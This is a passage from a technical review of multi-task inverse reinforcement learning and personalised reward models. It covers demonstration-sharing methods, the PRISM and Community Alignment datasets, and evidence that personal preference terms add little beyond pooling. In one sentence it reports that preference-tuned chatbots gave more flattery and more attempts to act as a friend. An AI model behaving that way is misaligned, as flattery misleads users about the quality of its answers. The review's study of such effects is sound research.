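For d unknown numbers, Amin and colleagues prove that this method makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks arrive. They also show that any method's worst-case number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is about 1,065 corrections, more than any reasonable user would tolerate. But the bound allows for an adversary choosing the sequence of tasks, and ordinary tasks should need far fewer corrections. If the person demonstrates single runs instead of complete behaviour, the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε². The tasks arrive in sequence, as in continual learning, but forgetting isn't a problem because the ellipsoid retains the effect of every earlier correction.

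This second guarantee limits the number of mistakes, but the learner may never find θ⋆. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, without learning anything about θ⋆ that doesn't affect that task.

Variation can also come from the people who give the demonstrations. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two or more experts who share one reward function but act in different environments or discount future rewards at different rates. Their combined behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant if and only if a matrix satisfies a checkable rank condition. If the experts instead have different, unknown reward functions, a second expert's behaviour adds a second unknown and doesn't help the learner unless it can also assume something about how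 the reward functions are related.

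## Multi-task learning from demonstrations

A learner can use all the experts' behaviour to estimate both their reward functions and how those functions are related. It doesn't have to assume the exact relationship in advance.

### Learning the prior along with the rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this with a model that has three layers. The bottom layer is the data, a demonstration d_m for each task m. The middle layer is each task's reward function ρ_m, which the learner wants to know. All these reward functions come from a common distribution ψ, and the top layer, η, expresses the designer's initial beliefs about what ψ might be:

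$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad \rho_m \sim \psi, \qquad d_m \sim \text{noisily optimal behaviour under } \rho_m.$$

Suppose nine commuters' trips clearly show that they avoid tolls. A tenth takes a road that is both scenic and free, which could equally well indicate a taste for scenery. From the nine clear cases, the learner infers that toll-averse reward functions are more likely under ψ, so it treats toll aversion as the more likely explanation for the tenth commuter's choice.

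The simplest way to compute the answer is by sampling. The learner draws a candidate ψ from η, draws a reward function for each task from that ψ, and computes the noisily optimal behaviour for each reward function. It repeats this many times, weights each draw by the probability of all the demonstrations under it, and averages. But a draw gets a large weight only if it fits every task at once. With ten tasks, if one draw in ten fits any particular task, only about one in ten billion fits them all. Better samplers start from draws that already fit and change them a little at a time, but they still have to solve a planning problem for each reward function they try. Gleave and Habryka consider the inference intractable even for moderately sized environments.

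Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also offer a version that doesn't assume a formula for people's mistakes. The designer specifies only how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is. The learner infers which policies (rules for choosing actions) could have produced the demonstrations, then looks for reward functions under which those policies would be about as close to optimal as the designer specified.

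They tested the approach with simulated demonstrators in small random environments, using one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, the multi-task model led to better behaviour than a pooled model, which assumed one reward function for everyone. As the number of tasks grew, the multi-task model improved and the pooled model slowly got worse. The true reward functions came from the kind of hierarchy the multi-task model assumes, so the results are good evidence that the inference works but little evidence about whether human preferences fit the hierarchy.

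### When nobody labels the demonstrations

Often the learner doesn't know which demonstrations share a goal. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely on one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. If the driver doesn't announce the goal, the learner has to infer both the goals and which trip served which.

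Their method alternates between two steps. Given a guess at the reward weights θ_k of each cluster k and at the share p_k of trips that belong to it, the learner computes the probability that trip τ_i belongs to cluster k:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{p_k \, P(\tau_i \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_{l} p_l \, P(\tau_i \mid \theta_l)}.$$

It then runs IRL once per cluster, counting each trip in proportion to z_ik, updates the clusters' shares, and repeats these steps. If the careful and hurried clusters are equally common, a trip with probability 0.004 under the careful reward function and 0.001 under the hurried one counts 80% towards the careful cluster and 20% towards the hurried one. For a new trip, the learner computes the same probabilities, uses them as weights to average the clusters' reward functions, and plans for the average.

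*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim) removes the need for the designer to choose the number of clusters. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a new cluster is always possible. Before the learner looks at a trip, the trip's probability of belonging to an existing cluster is proportional to the number of other trips in that cluster, and its probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to a constant α. If the other trips form clusters of seven and three and α = 1, these probabilities are 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11. The learner then adjusts them according to how well each cluster's reward function explains the trip.

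Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. They measured how much value an agent loses under the driver's true reward function when it plans with the learned one instead.

| Method | Average loss of value | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each demonstration | 0.52 | – |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 |
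| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process (normal prior) | 0.36 | 3.1 |

Giving the older method the correct number of clusters produced the worst result. The method found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it must often have merged drivers who wanted different things, and this was far more harmful than not sharing at all. Some of the difference may be due to the separate learner using a different IRL algorithm.

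In a separate test on an 8 × 8 grid, neither clustering method did much better than learning from each agent individually when there were few demonstrations per agent. The methods couldn't reliably group the demonstrations that belonged together. This is awkward because a shortage of demonstrations is the main reason to share data.

Clustering also wastes information even when it gets the groups right. Once the learner has fixed an assignment c of demonstrations to clusters, Choi and Kim's posterior splits into separate factors:

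$$P(c, r_1, \dots, r_K \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{data in cluster } k \mid r_k)\, P(r_k).$$

No factor contains both r₁ and r₂, and the designer fixes the prior P(r_k) in advance, so the learner can't use what it learns about one cluster to update its expectations about another. If careful and hurried drivers dislike collisions equally, the learner has to learn this twice. If a third cluster had only one demonstration, the learner couldn't use the other two clusters to help infer its reward function. Gleave and Habryka make this objection to both clustering methods, which they say reduce the problem to several single-task ones. A designer could fix this by also learning the prior over the clusters' reward functions, as in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchy, but this would make the computation harder again.

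### Pulling each task towards the mean

Gleave and Habryka return to labelled demonstrations and look for a cheaper way to share. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, in which reward is a weighted sum of features, such as kilometres of scenic road. Many policies produce the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and this method picks the most random of them, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. ("Causal" means that an action may depend on what has already happened but not on what happens later.)

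The resulting policy is noisily optimal. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in the same noisy way, the policy and values satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \quad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. To share between tasks, Gleave and Habryka subtract a penalty from each task's log-likelihood. For task i with n_i demonstrations, the learner maximises

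$$J_i(\theta_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)} \mid \theta_i\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2,$$

where θ̄ is again the tasks' current average. If we hold θ̄ fixed during the update, the gradient is

$$\nabla J_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \Big( F\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\big) - F(\pi_i) \Big) - \lambda\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta),$$

where F(τ) is the feature total of a demonstration and F(π_i) is the total that the current model expects. Suppose a commuter's only recorded trip includes 3 km of scenic road where the model expected 2 km. The data push the scenery weight up with a force of 1. If the weight is now 0.5, the mean is 0.1 and λ = 1, the penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.4, so it rises. It stops rising when the two forces balance.

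Gleave and Habryka's printed objective has a plus sign before the penalty, which doesn't match their gradient. Their gradient also averages over demonstrations, whereas the version above sums over them. This affects what λ means, because the penalty's weight relative to the data shrinks as demonstrations accumulate in the summed version but stays the same in the averaged one.

The extra computation is tiny, since the learner only has to keep a running mean and subtract one more term. But it needs demonstrations from all the tasks during training. Lifelong IRL, covered in a later section, relaxes this requirement.

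### The gridworld experiment

Gleave and Habryka test the method on a 9 × 9 map of cells containing dirt, grass, lava, gold, silver or walls. An agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side 20% of the time. Of the three reward functions, A rewards silver and is neutral about gold, B rewards gold and is neutral about silver, and A+B rewards both. The rewards for dirt, grass and lava do not vary across the three functions.

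Each of the three reward functions serves in turn as the new task, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations, while the other two have 1,000 each. A simulated planner generates the demonstrations. The learner doesn't know what the cells contain, so it has to estimate a separate reward for every cell. Gleave and Habryka compare their method with pooling and with single-task IRL, which uses only the new task's demonstrations. They repeat each experiment with five random seeds.

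The multi-task method led to near-optimal behaviour in all five runs after two demonstrations of the new task, and in the best run after one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 in its best run, and several of its runs still earned negative total reward after 100. Data from the other tasks therefore replaced at least 48 demonstrations of the new task. However, the method used 2,000 demonstrations of those other tasks, so it saves effort only if someone has already collected them or will reuse them for many new tasks.

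Pooling worked well when A+B was the new task but never earned a positive reward on A or B. When A is the new task, all 2,000 other demonstrations come from agents that like gold, and only half come from agents that also like silver. A's own demonstrations make up less than 5% of the pool. The pooled model therefore learns to seek gold, which gives A no reward. When A+B is the new task, the pool contains demonstrations from agents that like gold and from agents that like silver, and seeking either is nearly optimal for an agent that likes both.

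The penalty lets the learner keep the rewards for dirt, grass and lava that it learned from the other tasks, so A's few demonstrations mainly have to correct the rewards for gold and silver. Every method failed on A and B when it had no demonstrations from the task.

Gleave and Habryka tried λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A λ of 0.1 gave the highest average reward and the most consistent results, and they used it for the comparison above. They suspect that λ = 1 made the learner too sensitive to the particular demonstrations it had seen from the other tasks. With 20 demonstrations, all three values gave near-optimal behaviour, so the choice of λ matters most when the designer has the least data for making it. Gleave and Habryka selected the λ for the two-demonstration result on the same problem, whereas a company with two trips from a new commuter would have to choose λ using data from other commuters.

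All three tasks also used the same map, so the lava stayed in the same place and the learner could reuse what it knew about a lava cell. The experiment doesn't show whether that knowledge would transfer to a different map, where the learner would need to recognise lava in new places.

### Which differences to penalise

A squared penalty suits tasks whose rewards differ slightly everywhere, but the rewards for one person's goals may differ a lot in a few states. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) assumes that each person has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible to pursue a particular goal. For instance, someone crossing rough ground always dislikes the same hills, and only the destination changes. Despite the word "meta" in the title, the method is multi-task learning in the sense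 used here, because it fits a known set of tasks together.

Li and Burdick compare several penalties on the difference between a task's reward function and the baseline. On simulated terrain, with up to 16 tasks and up to ten demonstrations of each, sharing information across tasks made the learned rewards more accurate. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, worked best on average. A difference of 10 at the goal gives a penalty of 9.5 under the Huber loss, compared with 50 under half the squared difference, so the learner can add a large reward there without flattening it towards the baseline. A penalty based on entropy did very badly, so the form of the penalty matters as well as its strength.

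They then applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, recording how the patients shifted their weight when told to lean in different directions. Correlations between the learned reward and an "ideal" reward for the instructed direction ranged from about −0.39 to 0.50, and many were negative. The method isn't necessarily flawed, since an injured patient may be unable to move as instructed. But these results are no evidence that the gains on simulated terrain carry over to people.

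### A common-sense reward

Sometimes a designer knows what the goal is and wants to learn how the person likes things done. It is fairly easy to reward a household robot for taking out the rubbish. It is much harder to write down that it should also move gently, save electricity and close the cupboard doors. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward for task t into a known part for the goal and an unknown "common-sense" part that all tasks share:

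$$r_t = \bar r_t + r_{\text{CS}}.$$

This has the same form as the fixed θ⋆ and known R_t of Amin and colleagues, but Glazer and colleagues learn the shared part with a neural network and have no guarantee of finding it.

They use adversarial IRL. One network, the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. In task t, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

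$$D_t = \frac{e^{f + \bar r_t}}{e^{f + \bar r_t} + \pi_t(a \mid s)},$$

where f is the learned estimate of r_CS. Each task has its own agent with policy π_t, but f is the same for all of them. Because the formula already includes the known reward for the goal, f only has to account for whatever else distinguishes the expert's behaviour.

Most work on IRL tests whether the agent trained alongside the reward imitates the expert. Glazer and colleagues test whether a new agent, trained from scratch on the finished reward, behaves as desired. This is a harder test, because the discriminator only has to guide the current agent during training, and its final version may be useless for training a new one.

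The experiments use a simulated robot arm and two deliberately simple common-sense rewards. One favours moving the hand at a target speed of 0.8, and the other favours actions of a target size of 3. When the speed reward was learned from a single task, the original agent reached the target speed, but a new agent trained on the learned reward did not, even in the same task. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18, despite 60,000 demonstrations.

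Next, they used five versions of one task with different targets, such as a drawer in five different places, and 10,000 demonstrations from each. New agents reached 82–93% of the desired speed on new targets in the same task, but only 20–50% on different tasks. Since there were slightly fewer demonstrations in total than before, their variety must explain the improvement on new targets.

Finally, they trained on several different tasks and tested on one that the reward learner had not seen:

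| Agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Task success | Action size (target 3) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the true reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Trained on the goal reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Multi-task IRL without the split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| Goal reward plus learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and the expert for speed, and 86% for action size. Multi-task IRL without the split did worse than ignoring common sense, even though it also had demonstrations of the test task. An agent trained on the goal reward alone reached 40% of the target speed. The 20–50% in the previous experiment was similar, which suggests that a reward learned from one kind of task helped very little with other kinds.

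These results support using varied tasks to reduce the ambiguity of IRL. However, the method used tens of thousands of demonstrations, so the results do not show that it can learn from few. A target speed is also about as simple as a common-sense reward can be, and a reward for closing cupboard doors may be much harder to learn.

### Larger environments

Gleave and Habryka's original algorithm needs a finite environment whose rules the learner already knows, and their attempt to extend it with neural networks and meta-learning (covered in a later section) ran into difficulties. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether sharing works at a larger scale. The goal is to predict how people will behave when circumstances change, such as how commuters will reroute when a train line closes. This requires knowing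 what each commuter would do in places they have never visited.

Instead of assuming that people's rewards have a shared basis, Tran and colleagues assume that their choices do. For each person i, state s and action a, they model how much more likely the action is than a reference action a₀:

$$\log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = W_i^{\top} \Phi(s,a).$$

Φ consists of k functions that everyone shares, and W_i is person i's list of k weights. Suppose a commuter has never been to the harbour. The learner can estimate the commuter's weights from their trips elsewhere and Φ at the harbour from other people's trips, then multiply the two to predict what the commuter would do there.

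This works only if the harbour's visitors are varied enough. If they all have the same attitude to tolls, we can't learn from any number of their trips how someone with a different attitude would behave there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting data. Removing observations from the tasks that revealed most about one shared direction increased errors in that direction more than removing the same number of other observations.

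To get from choices to rewards, the learner has to undo the planning, which is the slow part of IRL. Tran and colleagues fix a normalisation, such as requiring each state's rewards to average zero over the actions, and assume that everyone's true rewards satisfy it. The reward function is then linear in the logarithms above, except for a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the learner ignores that term, it can do the slow calculation once for each of the k shared functions and combine the results for any number of people. Their error bounds cover the exact calculation, but their main experiments use this shortcut, which they report makes little or no difference to accuracy.

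The experiments use three simulated environments: a 19 × 19 grid of four rooms in which the agent sees only its surroundings, a highway with continuously varying speeds and positions, and a recommender system with 6,561 states. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person had not visited but others had, with 128 tasks and 500 recorded decisions per task.

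| Method | Highway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared functions (Tran and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate IRL for each task | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The benefits of sharing extend beyond a 9 × 9 grid, though their size varies a lot. They are largest in the recommender, where users tire of topics and so leave large parts of the environment unexplored. On the highway, clustering did as well as the shared method, and in tests that varied the amount of data, separate IRL did nearly as well once it had 10,000 decisions per task. In the four rooms, the shared method's correlation of 0.53 was higher than the alternatives' but still leaves much of the reward function unknown. Pooling did poorly in all three environments, as it had on Gleave and Habryka's tasks A and B. With 128 tasks, the shared method was also 4 to 13 times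 as fast as separate IRL.

Better rewards are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Tran and colleagues test this only in the recommender, by increasingly withholding each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into less familiar states. The quality of the shared method's predicted behaviour stayed about the same, while two single-task methods lost about 17 percentage points of their score for every additional 10% of time users spent in such states.

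The simulated people in these environments have rewards built from four hidden dimensions, which favours a method that looks for a few shared functions. Tran and colleagues leave validation on real behavioural data as an open problem. Gleave and Habryka also used programs following known reward functions as demonstrators, as did Glazer and colleagues, so the large savings in demonstrations have yet to be reproduced with people.

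## Multi-task learning from many users' comparisons

Demonstrations from real people are scarce, but thousands of people have compared chatbot replies for researchers, who have published the comparisons with an anonymous label for each person. Researchers can use these datasets to find out how much real people's preferences differ, which the designer of a simulation decides in advance, and whether a reward model can learn the differences from the few comparisons each person makes.

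Training on many users' answers can improve a reward model in two ways, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose a general-purpose reward model correctly predicts 60% of the choices a company's users make. The company trains it further on everyone's answers, with separate weights for each person, and accuracy rises to 66%. Some of the six points may come from pooling, which teaches the model what these users mostly like, and the rest from personalisation, which teaches it how each person differs from the group. To separate the two, the company has to train a version without the separate weights on the same answers. If that version reaches 65%, personalisation has contributed one of the six points.

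### Low-rank reward modelling

*LoRe* (short for low-rank reward modelling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits a shared basis to many chatbot users at once. It uses a reward model already trained on general preference data to turn each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The reward model stays frozen, so it has to process each reply only once.

For each comparison, let Δ be the embedding of the preferred reply minus the embedding of the rejected one. With a shared basis V of K dimensions and a list of K weights w_i for each person, the learner minimises

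$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\Delta \in D_i} \log \sigma\big(\Delta^{\top} V w_i\big), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1.$$

This is the multi-task objective with V as the shared parameters θ₀ and w_i as person i's own parameters θ_i. Training alternates between adjusting V and the weights, using everyone's answers. For a new person, the learner freezes V and fits only that person's K weights.

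Suppose the basis has two dimensions, detail and warmth. Reply A scores 3 on detail and 1 on warmth, and reply B scores 1 and 2. If a newcomer starts with weights of 0.5 on each, A leads by 0.5 and the model gives it a 62% chance of being chosen. The newcomer picks B, so the learner moves weight from detail to warmth. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B leads by 0.4 and has a 60% chance. (Training doesn't attach names like "detail" to the dimensions it finds, and they may not correspond to anything a person would name.)

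Because the weights cannot be negative, a basis with one dimension cannot represent two people who want opposite things. The learner needs a second dimension that points the other way.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the older one, for which researchers recruited 1,500 people and encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects, where disagreement is likely. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), each participant wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. At every later turn they rated two more replies from that model.

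Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected Community Alignment, which covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose their favourite of four replies at each turn. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two datasets includes these figures:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
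| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A "comparison" here is one turn, so a choice among four replies counts as one comparison, even though it can supply three training pairs, one for each rejected reply.

The datasets also differ in how the replies were made. PRISM's came from 21 language models, each answering independently. Zhang and colleagues argue that such replies are too alike. In a test on everyday prompts, 60–80% of sets of four replies sampled this way contained none expressing traditional values, or none expressing values of economic and physical security, so a person who would have preferred such a reply could not choose one.

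To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts, had a language model choose the preferred reply according to one value at a time, such as tradition, and trained chatbots on these choices. When the choices were between PRISM's original replies, the trained chatbots beat the original model at expressing the chosen value at a rate close to chance. When the replies came from a single model told to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", they did so around 70–90% of the time. The experiment tested one artificial preference at a time, not whether a model can tell many people's preferences apart, but it shows that the replies on offer can prevent a model from learning even a perfectly consistent preference. Community Alignment generates replies in the second way, so it should be better than PRISM for studying personal differences.

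### LoRe's reported gains

Bose and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, on workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on PRISM. Each simulated user scores replies with its own mixture of ten existing reward models. The table gives accuracy for new users, whose answers the learner had not used to find the basis.

| Data | Answers per newcomer | Base reward model | Pooled model | LoRe |
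|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse users | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, similar users | 9 | 83.7% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit, 100 answers per earlier user | 50 | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 answers per earlier user | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In the simulation, personalisation helps more when users are more diverse, as expected. On Reddit, LoRe's lead over the pooled model falls from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the number of answers from each earlier user rises from 100 to 150, because the pooled model improves by 4.3 points while LoRe hardly changes. With only 20 earlier users, the pooled model had to fit 4,096 weights to 2,000 or 3,000 answers. It probably had too little data even with 3,000, so some of LoRe's lead may reflect a weak pooled baseline.

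The PRISM result is the most impressive but also the least believable. LoRe gains ten points over pooling from about four two-way answers per user, even though four such answers can form only 16 patterns. It also does exactly as well for new users as for those in its training data.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, reports two errors in the code that Bose and colleagues released. In the more serious one, the code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a Python list, so the rejected replies reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the rejected reply from this punctuation, even in the test data, without learning anything about preferences. The other error was that the code treated an internal part of the base reward model as its scoring layer.

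Accuracy was about 98% with the released code and about 59% after the corrections, roughly the same as the base reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues say that, according to private correspondence with the LoRe team, the formatting bug caused the difference between the published and corrected accuracies.

That explanation doesn't quite fit the published table, which gives LoRe 71% on PRISM rather than 98%. The pooled model could have used the brackets just as easily, but it scored 62.5% across earlier users and newcomers. The published runs may have used a different version of the code. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or a reply, and whether the bug affected the Reddit and simulated results is unclear. The PRISM gain should count for little until someone reproduces it on clean text.

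### Splitting weights into shared and personal parts

Eldagla and colleagues built their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), to measure pooling and personalisation separately. They write each person's weights as a population part and a personal deviation:

$$w_i = \bar w + \delta_i, \qquad r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_i).$$

This combines a shared basis with a common mean. The learner minimises the average Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs plus two penalties,

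$$\lambda_{\text{pop}} \lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_i\rVert^2.$$

The second penalty pulls everyone towards the population, much as Gleave and Habryka's penalty does for demonstrations. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's, so two people can want opposite things along a single dimension. Eldagla and colleagues test what the personal parts contribute by setting every δ_i to zero after training and measuring accuracy again.

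This test used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable pairs and a median of 225. Each choice yields up to three pairs, so 225 pairs represent about 75 decisions. The test data consisted of whole held-out conversation turns, so no decision contributed pairs to both the training and the test data.

The base reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out pairs. With five or more shared dimensions, RBD did better by 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points, and the corrected LoRe did worse by 3.2. LoRe was correct on 99.5% of its training pairs but only about 61% of held-out pairs, while RBD was correct on 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to RBD's penalties, which kept it from memorising. With one dimension, LoRe could memorise little, and its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the base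 model's.

RBD's entire gain came from the population part. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is about six pairs in a test set of 9,010. The change stayed within noise for nine settings of λ_δ, including zero, so it probably wasn't caused by the penalty flattening the personal deviations. The result also held among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, so a modest increase in data per person did not help.

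For the few-shot test, Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 people, froze V and w̄, and fitted only a personal deviation for each of 60 newcomers:

| Pairs from each newcomer | Population part only | With personal deviation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.64% | 65.40% | −1.24 ± 1.29 points |
| 10 | 66.64% | 65.50% | −1.14 ± 0.97 points |
| 25 | 66.64% | 66.30% | −0.34 ± 0.36 points |
| 50 | 66.64% | 66.11% | −0.53 ± 0.34 points |

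The base reward model scored 63.76% on these newcomers. Learning from other people's answers raised accuracy by nearly three points for newcomers who had answered nothing. Adding a newcomer's own first five pairs then lowered it by 1.24 points, but that loss is smaller than its spread across three runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. There is stronger evidence that newcomers' own answers didn't help, since they produced no gain at any of the four sizes. When people barely differ, shrinkage should give a newcomer's few answers almost no weight, and a fixed penalty may have been too weak to do this at five pairs.

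Other checks also suggest the annotators had much in common. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 of them into two halves and trained a population model on each. The model from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own model. But a population model trained on PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base model's 63.6%. What a population model learns may therefore depend on a dataset's prompts and replies as well as its annotators.

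### What the controls rule out

A method that finds no personal preferences may simply be unable to find them. Eldagla and colleagues tested for this by planting some.

Sixty artificial users, who each liked some qualities in a reply and disliked others, judged the same pool of 1,200 replies. At least two users disagreed about which reply was better for 37% of the distinct pairs. A single reward direction for everyone scored 52%, while each user's own learned direction scored 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction scored 40 percentage points higher than that of a randomly chosen other user. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

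This comparison with another user's weights is stricter than the usual one with a pooled model. A personalised model might beat a pooled one because it has more parameters or a better training procedure. If its advantage comes from fitting the individual user's preferences, that advantage should disappear with another user's weights.

On the artificial users, LoRe's constraint lowered its score when there was only one shared dimension. LoRe scored 51%, while RBD scored 89%. With two shared dimensions, LoRe also scored 89%.

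The second control uses PRISM's real embeddings with only 15 pairs per person. Eldagla and colleagues picked one direction in the embedding and replaced the difference between preferred and rejected replies along it with an artificial one. Half of the planted preferences pointed one way and half the other. The model correctly predicted 54% of held-out pairs without the artificial difference, and 83% when it was half as long as the typical difference between two replies. Personal directions scored 88% in this test, and a single direction for everyone scored 57%.

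So 15 pairs per person are enough to find a strong, polarised preference that lies along one direction of the embedding. Real preferences could be weaker or take another form. The signal was also in the embedding by construction, so the test cannot show whether the frozen reward model discards information that matters to individuals. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their result concerns what RBD can recover, not whether individual preferences exist. Even among the artificial users, RBD matched only about half to their own planted direction.

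Average accuracy could also hide large gains for a few unusual annotators, whom a company might care about a great deal. If personal weights improved accuracy by ten points for four of the 200 annotators and did nothing for the others, average accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the noise.

### Studies that find gains from personal terms

The best evidence for personalisation comes from its intended users. Kirk and colleagues went back to PRISM's participants two years later, and 530 of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an off-the-shelf Llama model. The second was the same model after direct preference optimisation on everyone's pooled PRISM answers. The third, a personalised version, also learned ten extra input vectors for each person, which were placed before the prompt. Each person's vectors were a weighted mixture of components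 shared by all users, so this method also uses a shared basis, but in the chatbot instead of a reward model. The fourth received a written description of the user.

After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the one with the written description in 17.7%. They also rated whole conversations from 0 to 100. The pooled model beat the original by 4.33 points and the personalised model beat it by 5.78, so pooling accounts for about three quarters of the personalised model's gain. The 1.46-point difference between the personalised and pooled models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their difference in first choices narrowly missed significance, and the difference in how often people ranked each one first after a conversation was far from significant (p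 = 0.31).

Some of the benefit from pooling came from a general preference for longer replies. First replies averaged 306 characters from the original model and 355 from the two fine-tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, compared with the pooled model's 31% increase over the original. Kirk and colleagues also found more flattery and more attempts to act as a friend in the fine-tuned models' replies. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original after they adjusted for length, which they take as a sign that individual tailoring helps. However, none of the four chatbots used another participant's vectors, so the experiment can't show that the personalised model's small extra gain came from using the participant's own.

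Outdated preferences are probably not the main reason the gain was small, because 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Other reported gains are harder to compare with RBD's, mostly because of their baselines. *PAL* (Chen et al., 2025) reports accuracy on the Reddit data 1.7% higher for earlier users and 36% higher for newcomers than the previous best method. A lead that large over another personalised method can arise because the other method performs poorly for newcomers. When Bose and colleagues ran PAL, it beat a pooled model for Reddit newcomers by 4.9 points with 100 answers per earlier user, but trailed it by half a point with 150. Liu and colleagues, who used the same Reddit data, also compare with the best competing method, and each of their five annotators supplied more than 20 times as many comparisons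 as RBD had for a typical person. Personal terms may well be worth fitting at that scale, but few users will ever answer 5,000 questions. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) reports gains from meta-learning the starting weights on a shared basis, which the next section covers.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for this purpose. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses PRISM but adds 50 annotations per prompt from language models, so its results partly reflect how a language model plays a role. Kirk and colleagues tested such role-play by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversation transcripts. Its rankings matched the overall popularity of the four chatbots almost perfectly, except that they put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. But it identified a participant's own favourite in only 40% of trials, compared with 25% by guessing.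 The simulated users therefore detected the effect of fine-tuning well but were unreliable on the much smaller effect of personalisation.

### Where individual differences could be hiding

Zhang and colleagues found more disagreement when they controlled the options. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, they offered replies written to express opposite values, and people within every country differed widely in their choices. Part of that spread is chance, because each person saw only 20 prompts. About seven of those would have concerned each of the two main value dimensions, and choosing at random on seven prompts would also produce a wide range of averages across people. Still, it is plausible that people disagree more about a religious and a secular reply to grief than about two similar answers from ordinary chatbots.

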